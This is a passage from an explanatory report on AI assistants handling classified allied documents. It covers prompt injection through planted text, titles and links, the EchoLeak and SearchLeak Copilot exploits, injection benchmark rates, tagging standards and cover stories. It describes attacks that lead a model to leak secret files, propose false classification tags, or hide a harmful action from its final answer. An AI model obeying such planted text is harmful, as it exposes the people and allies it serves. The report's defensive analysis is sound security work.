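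Older software has a similar weakness that developers know how to fix. In *SQL injection*, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a language model has no such separation. The model receives the user's request and the retrieved passages as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which part is data and train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. Blocking known phrases helps little, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

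### Secrecy and integrity

Security researchers use the word *integrity* for the trustworthiness of data. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, who like Bell and LaPadula worked at MITRE, proposed a model that protects integrity by reversing their rules. Each program and document gets an integrity level as well as a secrecy level:

| | Bell-LaPadula, for secrecy | Biba, for integrity |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read | Data at its own level or below | Data at its own level or above |
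| A program may write to | Data at its own level or above | Data at its own level or below |

Biba's ban on reading down keeps unreliable text away from programs that do important work. The ban on writing up stops unreliable programs from altering important data.

The two levels have to be separate because secret information is often untrustworthy. An intercepted enemy message may be TOP SECRET even though the enemy wrote it, while a public tide table may be reliable enough to plan a voyage. Bell-LaPadula also lets information flow freely to higher classification levels, so the shipping agent's unclassified notice could enter a SECRET report without breaking any rule.

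A document combined from several others takes the highest secrecy level among them and the lowest integrity level. D1 should therefore have the integrity level of the shipping agent's notice, unless somebody has checked the notice and vouched for it. Under Biba's strict rules, an assistant that can change important files could not read D1. This would prevent the attack on those files, but U1 would get no summary, and intelligence analysts would get no help with intercepted messages.

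A more flexible version of the model lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity level *i* to match the least trustworthy text it has read:

*i*(program after reading) = min(*i*(program before), *i*(document))

After reading D1, the assistant could still answer U1, but it could no longer change a file that requires higher integrity, such as the convoy's sailing orders. It could also still post to a low-integrity notice board, so the secrecy rules are still needed.

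David C recommends a stricter idea from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a language model that processes someone's text has its privileges reduced to that person's. An assistant that had read the agent's notice would have only a shipping agent's access and could not open D2. This would stop D2 from leaking, but U1 could no longer have the assistant compare D1 and D2 in the same session.

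### The confused deputy

The attack through D1 is an example of the *confused deputy* problem, which the programmer Norm Hardy named in 1988. Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. It had permission to write to a directory that held the company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. To prevent this, the compiler should use its own permission for its own files and the user's permission for any file the user names.

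The same remedy for an assistant is to filter passages by the user's attributes rather than by the assistant's own account. In the attack through D1, however, the assistant is already using the right person's permissions, and the attacker benefits because U1 is allowed to read D2.

To apply Hardy's remedy again, the software would have to use U1's permissions for what U1 asked for and the shipping agent's permissions for what the agent asked for. But when the model requests D2, the request contains no record of which words in the input led to it. David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit the damage it can do. Designers should assume that a successful attacker can do anything the assistant's tools allow.

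### False tags, hostile metadata and signatures

An attacker can also change the tag instead of the text. If an insider adds nation B to D2's release list, the decision point will let U2 read D2. Removing nation B from D1's list would cut U2 off from a report that U2 needs. A *false tag* makes the access rule return the wrong decision, so the attack works even in a system with no language model.

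The digital signatures used in data-centric security cover both the tag and the text, so they expose changes to either. NATO has a standard for binding tags to data, which matters when allies exchange documents.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the author's secret signing key signed this exact text with this exact tag. That establishes the document's origin, provided that nobody has stolen the key. It also shows that the document hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that its content deserves trust, which is part of Biba's broader sense of integrity. The planted sentence was already in D1 when nation B's software signed the report, so the signature covers it too. The signature also doesn't prove that the author chose the right tag or read the annex.

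If a model proposes the tags, planted text can also produce a false tag with a valid signature. Someone might add a sentence to a document instructing AI systems to treat the document as unclassified. If the model complies and the software automatically signs the proposed tag, every later signature check will succeed.

Hostile text can also appear in a document's metadata, such as its title, file name or handling notes. An assistant often needs the title to cite the source. If the software puts the title into the model's input, an instruction in the title can work as well as one in the body, and a scan of the body alone will miss it.

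A fixed rule is much harder to mislead this way because it compares each entry on a release list with a set of country codes, so an English sentence matches nothing and grants no access. In Yesil and colleagues' poster system, a language model makes the access decision, so an instruction in a poster's marking might influence it. Designers can reduce this risk by accepting only listed values in a tag and treating every title and comment as untrusted text.

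### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Researchers have shown that such attacks can work against a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak, a flaw listed as CVE-2025-32711 and disclosed in June 2025, let an outsider with no account extract an organisation's data by sending one crafted email, without the recipient clicking on anything (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The attack evaded Microsoft's existing classifier for detecting injected instructions.

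TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents as data Copilot can reach. The researchers who found the flaw objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data, an objection close to Biba's concern.

Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack and customers did not need to act.

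A year later, another security company, Varonis, found a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), an attacker could steal emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. This time the user had to click once on a link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary filters were unlikely to flag it. The attacker could reach only what the signed-in user could access. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no evidence of malicious use.

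The instruction in SearchLeak came from the link rather than from a stored document, so EchoLeak is the closer parallel to D1. But in both cases, somebody without access used the permissions of somebody who had it. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, describes another such flaw, which also involved a crafted link and was patched by Microsoft in August 2026.

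These attacks would be harder on a secret network. Both sent the stolen data over the internet, and ISOO's notice bars agencies from entering classified information into internet-connected AI systems. An attacker would need somewhere else to collect the data, such as a folder shared with an ally. But the staff of an isolated network may have to bring in and install each fix themselves, while Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer at once.

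### How often models follow planted instructions

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model take a specified harmful action and give no sign of it in the final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages a real outsider would often lack.

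Results since then vary widely. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when a simpler automatic check did. Newer or larger models did not always do better. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of runs, compared with only 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has much lower figures. The security company Gray Swan, which also ran the competition, tested models with 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

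| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

These figures depend on which attacks the testers know about. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with 4.8% in the table. The later version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The test conditions also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

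A stronger attacker makes a much bigger difference. Gray Swan also has an automated tool that refines its attacks, and it trained a new version on the same 40 coding scenarios that it used for the test. With 200 attempts at each scenario, 56.9% of the tool's attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. When Anthropic added *probes*, which inspect incoming data for planted instructions before the model acts on it, the rate fell to 12.8%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

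All the attacks that succeeded without probes went through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's software diverts requests that look like hacking. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the software may have diverted the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Testing a model alone isn't enough when the product can pass requests to another model.

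### Why a low rate can still be too high

If an adversary made 15 attempts against each of 200 analysts, and Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 1.0% applied, the adversary could expect to succeed against two of them. With a model whose rate is 24%, the adversary could expect to succeed against 48. Each wrongful release counted in earlier tests involved one request, but a misdirected assistant may be able to search everything its user can read. A company might accept that risk for lunch menus and meeting notes, but an intelligence agency can't undo the leak of an agent's name.

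The average success rate over all attempts also doesn't show how many kinds of task an attacker can eventually compromise, and a determined attacker needs only one attack that fits the target. Claude Opus 4.5 had the competition's lowest success rate for attacks, at 0.5% of attempts, but participants still found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

Repeated attempts help attackers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a different test in which the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt were independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Some tasks evidently resist many attacks in a row, but most fail within a hundred attempts.

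Real attackers face obstacles that these tests leave out. Someone who plants a sentence in a shipping notice may never learn whether it worked, and every failed attempt risks discovery. David C suggests logging the assistant's failed requests, because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. But if the agency uses a commercial model, an adversary could practise elsewhere. Attacks also carry over between models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

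### The case for trained defences

Some of these results also support training models to resist attacks. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training appear to matter more than its general ability. If so, developers can make models more resistant without waiting for them to become more capable.

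Separate detectors, which are also learned, can add protection. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. In Anthropic's September test of web browsing, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios when the company combined its probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With only 110 scenarios, the true success rate could still be nearly 3%, and the attacks had been developed against an older model.

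The best argument for trained defences is that fixed rules can't prevent every kind of misdirection. A rule can stop the assistant from posting D2 on a notice board, because it can check the destination. But it can't easily detect that a summary for U1 has left out the mines, since a short summary has to leave out most things. U1 then gets the warning only if the model disregards the planted sentence.

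Trained defences are therefore worth having even where fixed rules limit what the assistant can do, but they are much weaker as the only barrier between an outsider's text and a secret file. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

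## What happens to an ally's report that has no tag?

An organisation can keep planted text away from its assistant by excluding every document that nobody has vouched for, but this also excludes honest reports. D4, the convoy report that nation B sent without a machine-readable tag, never reaches the language model, and its absence can mislead a reader as badly as a planted sentence can.

### How D4 drops out

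Suppose the crew of one of nation B's patrol boats reports in D4 that a barge sank in the eastern channel on Tuesday, leaving eight metres of water above the wreck. The convoy's largest ship needs eleven. D1, written before the sinking, describes the two channels as equally deep. D2, which only nation A may read, warns of mines in the western channel.

The software that builds the search index may skip every file without a tag, in which case D4 never gets a vector. An administrator may also have hidden D4's folder from search. If neither has happened, the permission filter finds no release list for D4 and denies access by default.

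Companies can hide folders in this way with a Microsoft feature called Restricted Content Discovery. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), the feature removes whole sites from search, so Copilot Chat can't draw on their files. Copilot can still work on one of those files if the user opens it in Word, but that only helps someone who already knows the file exists.

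If the permission filter runs after the search, it can at least record that it dropped a relevant passage. If the index skipped D4, or the filter ran first, the system never compared D4 with the question and can't determine whether D4 was relevant. This is a drawback of filtering first, which is otherwise the better design.

The model then answers from whatever is left. Suppose both analysts ask which channel the convoy should use:

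| Reader | Documents the model receives | Likely advice |
|---|---|---|
| U1, without D4 | D1 and D2 | Use the eastern channel |
| U1, with D4 | D1, D2 and D4 | Use neither until somebody clears one |
| U2, without D4 | D1 | Use either channel |
| U2, with D4 | D1 and D4 | Use the western channel |

Without D4, the advice to U1 sends the largest ship onto the wreck. The advice would still read well and cite two genuine documents accurately. A table would show the missing information as an empty cell, but a paragraph gives no sign of it. Instructing the model to mention gaps wouldn't help much, because nothing in its input indicates that D4 exists.

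D4 would also have made the answer less confident. With both D1 and D4 in the input, a good model's answer would mention that they conflict about the eastern channel and that D4 is more recent. Without D4, the model has no conflict to mention, so U1 gets a more confident answer even though the evidence behind it is weaker.

Recovering one document doesn't guarantee a better answer if another stays hidden. Giving U2 the missing report steers nation B's ships away from the wreck and towards the mines, because nation A still withholds D2.

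Denying access is still the safer default for untagged documents, but the system does this without telling anyone who could fix the problem.

### Translating a foreign tag

D4 could drop out even with a tag if nation A's software can't interpret the tag. Countries use different levels and markings. For example, NATO has a level called RESTRICTED below CONFIDENTIAL, but the United States does not.

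Software handles this with a table of equivalents. Isode, a company that sells military messaging software, describes a policy file that controls how the software matches tags with clearances. Entries called "equivalences" in that file map other organisations' tags to local ones. Nation A's table might treat different versions of D4's tag as follows:

| Nation B's tag on D4 | Nation A's equivalent | Result for U1 |
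|---|---|---|
| SECRET, releasable to A and B | The same | May read |
| RESTRICTED, releasable to A and B | CONFIDENTIAL, releasable to A and B | May read, but at a higher level than nation B chose |
| SECRET, in a category called HARBOUR | None | Refused |
| SECRET, with a two-letter country code where nation A expects three letters | None | Refused |

U1 cannot tell the last two refusals from a deliberate one. Nation B may have wanted U1 to have the report, but a missing line in a table kept U1 from getting it.

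A translation *f* is safe if it never gives access to anyone whom the original tag *t* would have excluded:

readers(*f*(*t*)) ⊆ readers(*t*)

A table that translated every foreign tag as "nobody may read this" would pass that test perfectly, so testers also have to measure how many legitimate readers a translation loses. The losses can build up. If nation B uses a safe translation *g* to convert the tag back, then

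readers(*g*(*f*(*t*))) ⊆ readers(*f*(*t*)) ⊆ readers(*t*)

Each time a report passes between nations, its readership stays the same or shrinks. If nation B's RESTRICTED report becomes CONFIDENTIAL in nation A, it may return to nation B as CONFIDENTIAL, and some of nation B's staff can then no longer open it. Keeping the original tag alongside the translated one avoids this.

Tags also need translation when an assistant summarizes several documents together. Isode (2026) notes that software always checks a tag against a clearance and generally can't compare one tag with another. An assistant that combines D1 with a tagged version of D4 would have to convert both tags to one scheme before working out the join. If the table has no entry for nation B's tag, the summary has no valid tag either.

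### Common standards

Separate translation tables become unmanageable in a large alliance. If each of NATO's 32 members translated directly from every other member's scheme, the alliance would need 32 × 31 = 992 tables. With a common format, each member would need one table to translate into it and one to translate from it, or 64 in all.

NATO's common format for tags is STANAG 4774. A tag names the policy it follows, the level and any further categories. The reader must hold every value listed in a *restrictive* category, such as compartments, but only one of those in a *permissive* category, such as a release list. The standard defines how to write a tag but not what every entry means, so a valid tag can contain HARBOUR even if nothing in nation A's policy matches it.

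A companion standard, STANAG 4778, covers how to attach the tag to the data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) describes attachment methods of different types and strengths, and aims to keep the attachment consistent throughout the information's life and across organisations. NATO lists both standards for Federated Mission Networking, its framework for connecting national systems on joint operations.

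A tagged report can become untagged if its tag is in a separate file, because a clerk might forward only the report. Tighter attachment creates a different problem, because even the smallest change to a data object invalidates its tag and prevents its release from a classified network, according to INFODAS, which sells a tagging service. Even converting D4 to another file format would therefore leave it without a valid tag.

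The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) developed their own standard, ACP-240. According to Virtru (2025), a company that sells data-centric security, it is built on the Zero Trust Data Format, which attaches encryption and access rules to each data object. Encryption can also hide D4 from every search, because nation A's indexing software can't read the text if it can't obtain the key.

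The Five Eyes and NATO standards were moving apart until recently. Kille (2026) reports in *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards* that the board responsible for ACP-240 aligned it fully with NATO's standards for core tagging and access control early in 2026. The two groups met in May to plan for encryption, which still needs shared specifications for credentials, key management and a service that gives allies access to keys. Kille heads Isode and so has a commercial interest, but also edits a NATO standard. On this account, allies should be able to read each other's tags well before they can reliably open each other's encrypted files.

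Adopting ACP-240 will take longer than agreeing on it. AFCEA quotes Minks, a deputy director on the US Joint Staff, as wanting to get it to every acquisition authority in the department, which suggests many buyers are not yet using it.

### Exercises and old files

Allies test these tagging standards at CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability exercise. Isode mentions trials there among several nations in June 2025. Switzerland, which is not a NATO member, particularly emphasized tagging at the 2026 exercise. armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, says the tests ranged from observation to verification, but it gives no pass rates. The most useful number for D4 would be the share of allied reports that arrive with a tag the receiving system can evaluate.

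NATO Allied Command Transformation argues that transmitting data isn't enough and that the recipient must also be able to "understand, trust and act upon that information". D4 arrives in full but doesn't meet this standard.

Data-centric security has also been tried during a real deployment. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon planned to use it on a live network during a British-led maritime mission in 2025. Virtru's *Operation HIGHMAST Validates ACP 240* describes the result as a success, though Virtru is a supplier and would be expected to say so. It also quotes a complaint that people had to use older, network-based systems for some parts of the mission and the new approach for others. A report filed on the older systems could easily lack a tag that the new one needed.

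That complaint is about running two kinds of system side by side, not about an AI assistant, and it doesn't establish that anyone missed a report. D4's disappearance is therefore a prediction from how access rules work, not a known incident. Real losses would be hard to document, because an analyst who never received a report usually has no reason to look for it.

Older files, such as the Pentagon's backlog of paper records, will remain a problem even if every new report has a perfect tag. The security company Cyera estimates, according to NHI Mgmt Group, that controls based on tags miss about 40% of companies' files in Microsoft 365. The missed files include screenshots, compressed archives, source code and PDFs made from images. Cyera has an interest in a high figure, and an armed force's files may differ from a company's, but an ally's report could well arrive as a scan or a screenshot.

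### When the default is to permit

Many companies have the opposite default because, as Bertram notes, Copilot's blocking rules have nothing to match in an untagged library. If D4 were in such a library, Copilot could use it and warn U1 about the wreck.

Tagging therefore has opposite effects in the two systems. In the convoy's store, nobody can read D4 until it has a tag. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Auto-Label Policies to Protect Old Files from Copilot* (2025) describes using a trained classifier to find and tag old files so that Copilot can no longer see them. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* advises organisations to tag content before Copilot reaches it. This is sound advice for preventing leaks, but someone should also check what will disappear from Copilot's answers.

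In September, Microsoft's *RM570845* (2026) announced controls for its Cowork agent that would keep tagged sources out of its work. A later plan, which Windows Forum reported in December, would exclude untagged files only if software classified them as sensitive, a compromise between permitting them all and denying them all. It would exclude an untagged file of bank details but not an untagged lunch menu. But a classifier would probably label D4 sensitive because it concerns a military convoy and a hazard. The control would then exclude D4 because of the same content that makes it valuable to U1.

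The set of excluded files can also change without anyone touching the files. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), from the blog Information security and compliance, warns that Microsoft's improved classifiers will change which items a policy matches, and recommends testing for unexpected blocks or gaps. A software update might therefore exclude an untagged report that informed an answer the day before.

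A Microsoft 365 Copilot setting that excludes emails from outside the organisation is an even closer commercial parallel to losing an ally's report. Microsoft says that when an administrator turns it on, Copilot stops citing or summarising emails from external or untrusted domains but still answers from internal data. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, notes that the setting was still in preview in August and is off by default. The setting would block an attack like EchoLeak, which began with an external email, but it would also block a supplier's warning that a part is defective. The user could still read that warning in the inbox, whereas U1 has no other way to open D4.

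### A warning that gives away the secret

The simplest remedy for silent withholding is a notice that something is missing. Since July 2026, Copilot has shown a standard message when a data loss prevention policy keeps it from using content. According to Microsoft's *MC1441773* (2026), the message attributes the restriction to an organisational policy and also appears when the policy excludes external emails. The US Defense Department's version of Copilot now shows the message too. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) reports that organisations can now choose where a link in the message leads, so the link could take users to an office that handles requests.

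The new wording reveals less than Copilot's February reply to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, which confirmed that an internal reference to Project Bunny existed. But a message that appears only when a policy has blocked something relevant still reveals that relevant material exists. Someone could ask about Project Bunny, then about an invented project, and compare the replies.

For Copilot the harm is usually small, because these policies block files that the user already has permission to open. For D2 the harm could be an agent's death. Suppose U2 asks whether anyone has reported mines in the western channel and gets a notice that the system withheld material, then asks about the eastern channel and gets no notice. U2 has good reason to suspect that the western channel is mined, even though no passage from D2 reached the model.

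Making the notice less reliable doesn't solve this. The effect of a notice on a reader's beliefs depends on one ratio:

odds after the notice = odds before × P(notice | material withheld) / P(notice | nothing withheld)

Suppose the notice appears with 90% of answers from which the system has withheld something relevant, and with 10% of other answers. Seeing the notice multiplies the odds of hidden material by nine, so a reader who thought the chance was 1 in 20 should now think it is about 32%. A spy can make the same calculation as a navigator. Designers could show the notice with every answer so that it reveals nothing about whether material was withheld, but readers would soon ignore it.

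They can do better by separating the reasons for exclusion. Nation A restricted D2 deliberately, and a notice about it would undermine that decision, but nobody decided to keep D4 from U1. A notice that some reports have no readable tag mostly reveals a clerical failure, though it carries some risk, since one of those reports could be a secret document that lost its tag. A daily count for the whole convoy folder would reduce that risk, because U1 would learn that 12 reports were waiting for tags but not which questions they relate to.

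Under NATO's guidance on metadata, the producer of a document can also decide in advance how discoverable it should be. Nation B could let U1 find D4's title and an address for requests while still restricting the text. But that setting is itself metadata, so it doesn't help with a report that arrived without any.

### Cover stories in multilevel databases

Decades ago, designers of multilevel databases faced the problem of revealing that a hidden record exists. UTC's *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021), a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which an unclassified user tries to add a record for an employee named Ann, but the database already holds a SECRET record for her. If the database rejects the new record, the user can infer that a hidden one exists. If it overwrites the old record with the new one, an unclassified user has destroyed secret data.

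The usual answer is *polyinstantiation*, which means storing several records for the same thing at different levels. The database keeps both versions of Ann's record, and the unclassified user sees only the unclassified one. Officials can also use the technique to tell a deliberate lie, or *cover story*. Nation A might store two records for the western channel:

| Channel | Status | Tag |
|---|---|---|
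| Western | Mined | SECRET, nation A only |
| Western | Closed for dredging | SECRET, releasable to A and B |

U2 would see only the second record. The cover story would keep nation B's ships away from the mines without exposing the agent who reported the mines.

*Inference and Cover Stories*, a paper from the US National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, explains why a lie may protect a secret better than a blank. If a flight record leaves out the cargo, an uncleared user may become curious. Listing the cargo as "food" attracts less interest, even if the plane is carrying weapons. A cover story can also be true but vague, such as "equipment" for electronic equipment. Nation A could tell nation B only that the western channel is closed, which would damage the alliance less than a lie would if the truth came out.

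The paper describes two ways cover stories fail. Sometimes the truth is available elsewhere. In one example, a flight supposedly carries medical supplies, but unclassified tables link it to a pilot, the pilot to an organisation and the organisation to reconnaissance missions. A cover story can also conflict with what people see, as when Nation B's harbour pilots could expose the dredging story by noticing that there is no dredger.

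A cover story can also supply the missing clue. In the paper's other example, an organisation's speciality in Russian is CONFIDENTIAL, so unclassified users see only "Language". But the unclassified record includes the organisation's real phone number. A user can look up the number in a phone book, find the employees and check what they studied.

The paper turns this into a test. Let *p*₁ be the direct path from the organisation to its speciality, and *p*₂ a longer path that starts from something in the cover story. The level *L* of a path is the join of the levels of all the tables it passes through. The cover story could expose the secret if

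*L*(*p*₁) ≤ *L*(*p*₂) is false

Here the direct path is CONFIDENTIAL and the path through the phone book is unclassified, so the condition is false and the design is unsafe. A dredging notice that gave the phone number of a mine-clearance squadron would have the same flaw. A database designer can run this test because they know the tables and the links between them, but an assistant that searches ordinary text can connect documents in ways that nobody has listed.

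Cover stories also cause trouble for people who are allowed to know the truth. U1 is allowed to read both records about the western channel, and they contradict each other. *Cover Story Management* (Gabillon, 2014) calls polyinstantiation ambiguous for this purpose and proposes a separate formal way to represent cover stories. The ambiguity is worse for a language model, because two conflicting passages could be a secret and its cover story, or an honest disagreement like the one between D1 and D4. Nation A would have to mark the dredging record as false and tag that mark as nation A only, so that U2's assistant couldn't fetch it.

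Some databases put the word "restricted" in the cell instead of a false value. This avoids the contradiction but reveals that something is hidden. An assistant's designers face the same choice, and they shouldn't let the model invent a cover story, because it lacks information about what nation B can check. None of these techniques recovers D4 either, since nobody meant to hide it.

### Getting the report to someone who can use it

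It would be better to send the warning to a cleared reviewer instead of U1. After U1 asks a question, a separate program with access to the whole store could run the same search and list any relevant documents that the filter excluded for lack of a readable tag. It would send that list only to the reviewer. The program would need tight protection because it can read everything, but it wouldn't need to write any text for ordinary users.

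Reviewing the alerts may be manageable if the software groups them by document. Suppose analysts ask 500 questions a day and each search finds three relevant untagged passages. That makes 1,500 alerts, but if they come from only 40 documents, the reviewer has 40 decisions to make, which would take nearly seven hours at ten minutes each. The best reviewer for D4 would be a liaison officer from nation B, who can read it and may have the authority to release it to nation A.

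Quarantining untagged reports until somebody tags them is safer than releasing them, but it helps only if they are tagged while they are still useful. Automatic tagging can clear much of a backlog. Microsoft's *MC1461154* (2026) announces an increase in the daily limit on automatic tagging from 100,000 files per customer to 500,000. At the new limit, tagging 50 million files would take 100 days instead of 500. That is still too long for a report about a convoy that sails on Thursday, so the queue should start with documents that match current questions rather than the oldest ones.

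A provisional tag could get D4 to some readers sooner. It is safest to base the tag on where the report came from, because existing tests of machine tagging are too small and artificial to justify releasing secrets based on a model's reading of the text. If D4 arrived from nation B's headquarters over a SECRET link, software could tag it SECRET and for nation B only. U2 could then read it at once, and U1 could read it after nation B's liaison officer added nation A to the list. This method might miss that a report belonged in a compartment, so the tag should expire within hours unless a person confirms it.

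But U2 would then have D4 without D2, which points towards the mines. Before releasing D4 to U2, nation A would need to issue at least a bare warning that the western channel is closed. An automatic rule that considered D4 alone would miss the need for that warning. A reviewer who could see all the documents about the strait might catch it, which is a reason to give the reviewer the question and the assistant's answer as well as the excluded report.

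Organisations can measure how often reports disappear by planting harmless ones. Testers could write reports about an imaginary strait, so that no real crew acts on them, and give some no tag, some a foreign category, some the wrong kind of country code and some a broken signature. They would then ask questions whose correct answers depend on those reports. Removing a planted report should change the answer, whereas removing a restricted document in the test for leaks should not. If the answer stays the same, the planted report probably never reached the model or the model didn't use it.

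The testers should also record whether an alert reached the reviewer and how long the reviewer took to act. Even if 300 planted reports all got through, the true loss rate for similar reports could still be about 1%. Allies should send some of the test reports over their own networks, because a report that testers copy straight into the store skips the gateways and file conversions where a tag is most likely to get lost.

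## Can anyone check why access was given or refused?

Planted test reports can show how often a system loses documents, but not what happened to a particular document. Suppose D2 leaks a week after the convoy sails, and nation A's auditor has to find out how. The auditor will ask what each person saw, which rule allowed it, whether the same request would get the same result again, and whether the whole system obeys its policy.

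These four questions need different evidence. A list of opened files shows what people saw but not why the system gave them access, and a system that always gives the same result may be wrong every time.

| Auditor's question | Multilevel security | ABAC with written rules | System with learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was accessed? | The log lists the files each user opened | The same | The log must also list the passages the model received, because the user may have opened no file |
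| Which rule allowed it? | A comparison of two tags | A written rule, if the log holds the attribute values of that moment | A written rule for the filter, but none for what the model chose or decided |
| Would the same request get the same result? | Yes, if the tags are the same | Yes, if the rule and attributes are the same | Not always, even with identical inputs |
| Does the whole system obey its policy? | Developers proved this for a few designs, with exceptions | Software can check the rule, but not whether the attributes are true | Testers can estimate error rates for the learned parts |

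### The record of multilevel security

The US Defense Department made the most ambitious attempt to show that whole systems obey a policy. In 1983 it published criteria for grading commercial computer products, known as the Orange Book. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the number of evaluations that products completed in each class:

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
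|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, and an audit trail | 32 |
| B1 | Tags on data, and fixed rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were in class B2 or above, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same product.

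Even in class A1, developers had to prove only that the design specification matched a model such as Bell-LaPadula, not that the program matched the specification. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) quotes two specialists in automated proof, Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended the approach, arguing that a vendor would have released several new versions before anyone finished proving a whole system, and that finding flaws in the design brought the quickest benefit.

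Proving the code would also have been slow. On one early project, trained specialists verified two to six lines per working day. At that rate, the 10,000-line core of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, would have taken one specialist between 7 and 20 years.

The proofs also had to allow for programs that break the rules. A print spooler, which queues files for printing, has to read top-secret files and send unclassified ones to their own queue. The ban on writing to a lower classification level forbids this, so designers exempted the spooler as a *trusted* program. Someone then had to prove separately that it never mixed the two kinds of file. Lipner notes that systems were unusable without such exceptions, but the exceptions undermined the model's soundness.

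Covert channels also remained. Most systems stop one program from changing a file while another is reading it. A top-secret program can therefore send one bit at a time to an unclassified program by reading a shared file or leaving it alone. An auditor would find only permitted reads in the log. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that designers could not eliminate these channels in practice and slowed them down instead.

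Few customers would pay for this level of assurance. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even. In 1990, Digital Equipment cancelled a system that its developers thought could reach A1. Lipner, who made that decision, blames a lack of buyers. The Naval Research Laboratory also found an email system based on Bell-LaPadula almost unusable.

Lipner adds that by the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones. Most evaluated products were in the lower evaluation classes, so this is weak evidence against formal proof. For a single decision, multilevel security is still the easiest design to check, because the auditor only has to compare two tags.

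### What the rules left to people

Comparing tags would not have explained what went wrong in Jack Teixeira's case. He maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts and held a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented information. His job required access to the Pentagon's top-secret network, and that access also let him read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691) Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) notes that maintaining the system did not require reading its contents.

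Many people in the unit believed that having a clearance and an account meant they were approved to look at anything they could find. The unit also encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission, which made it harder to question anyone's need to know.

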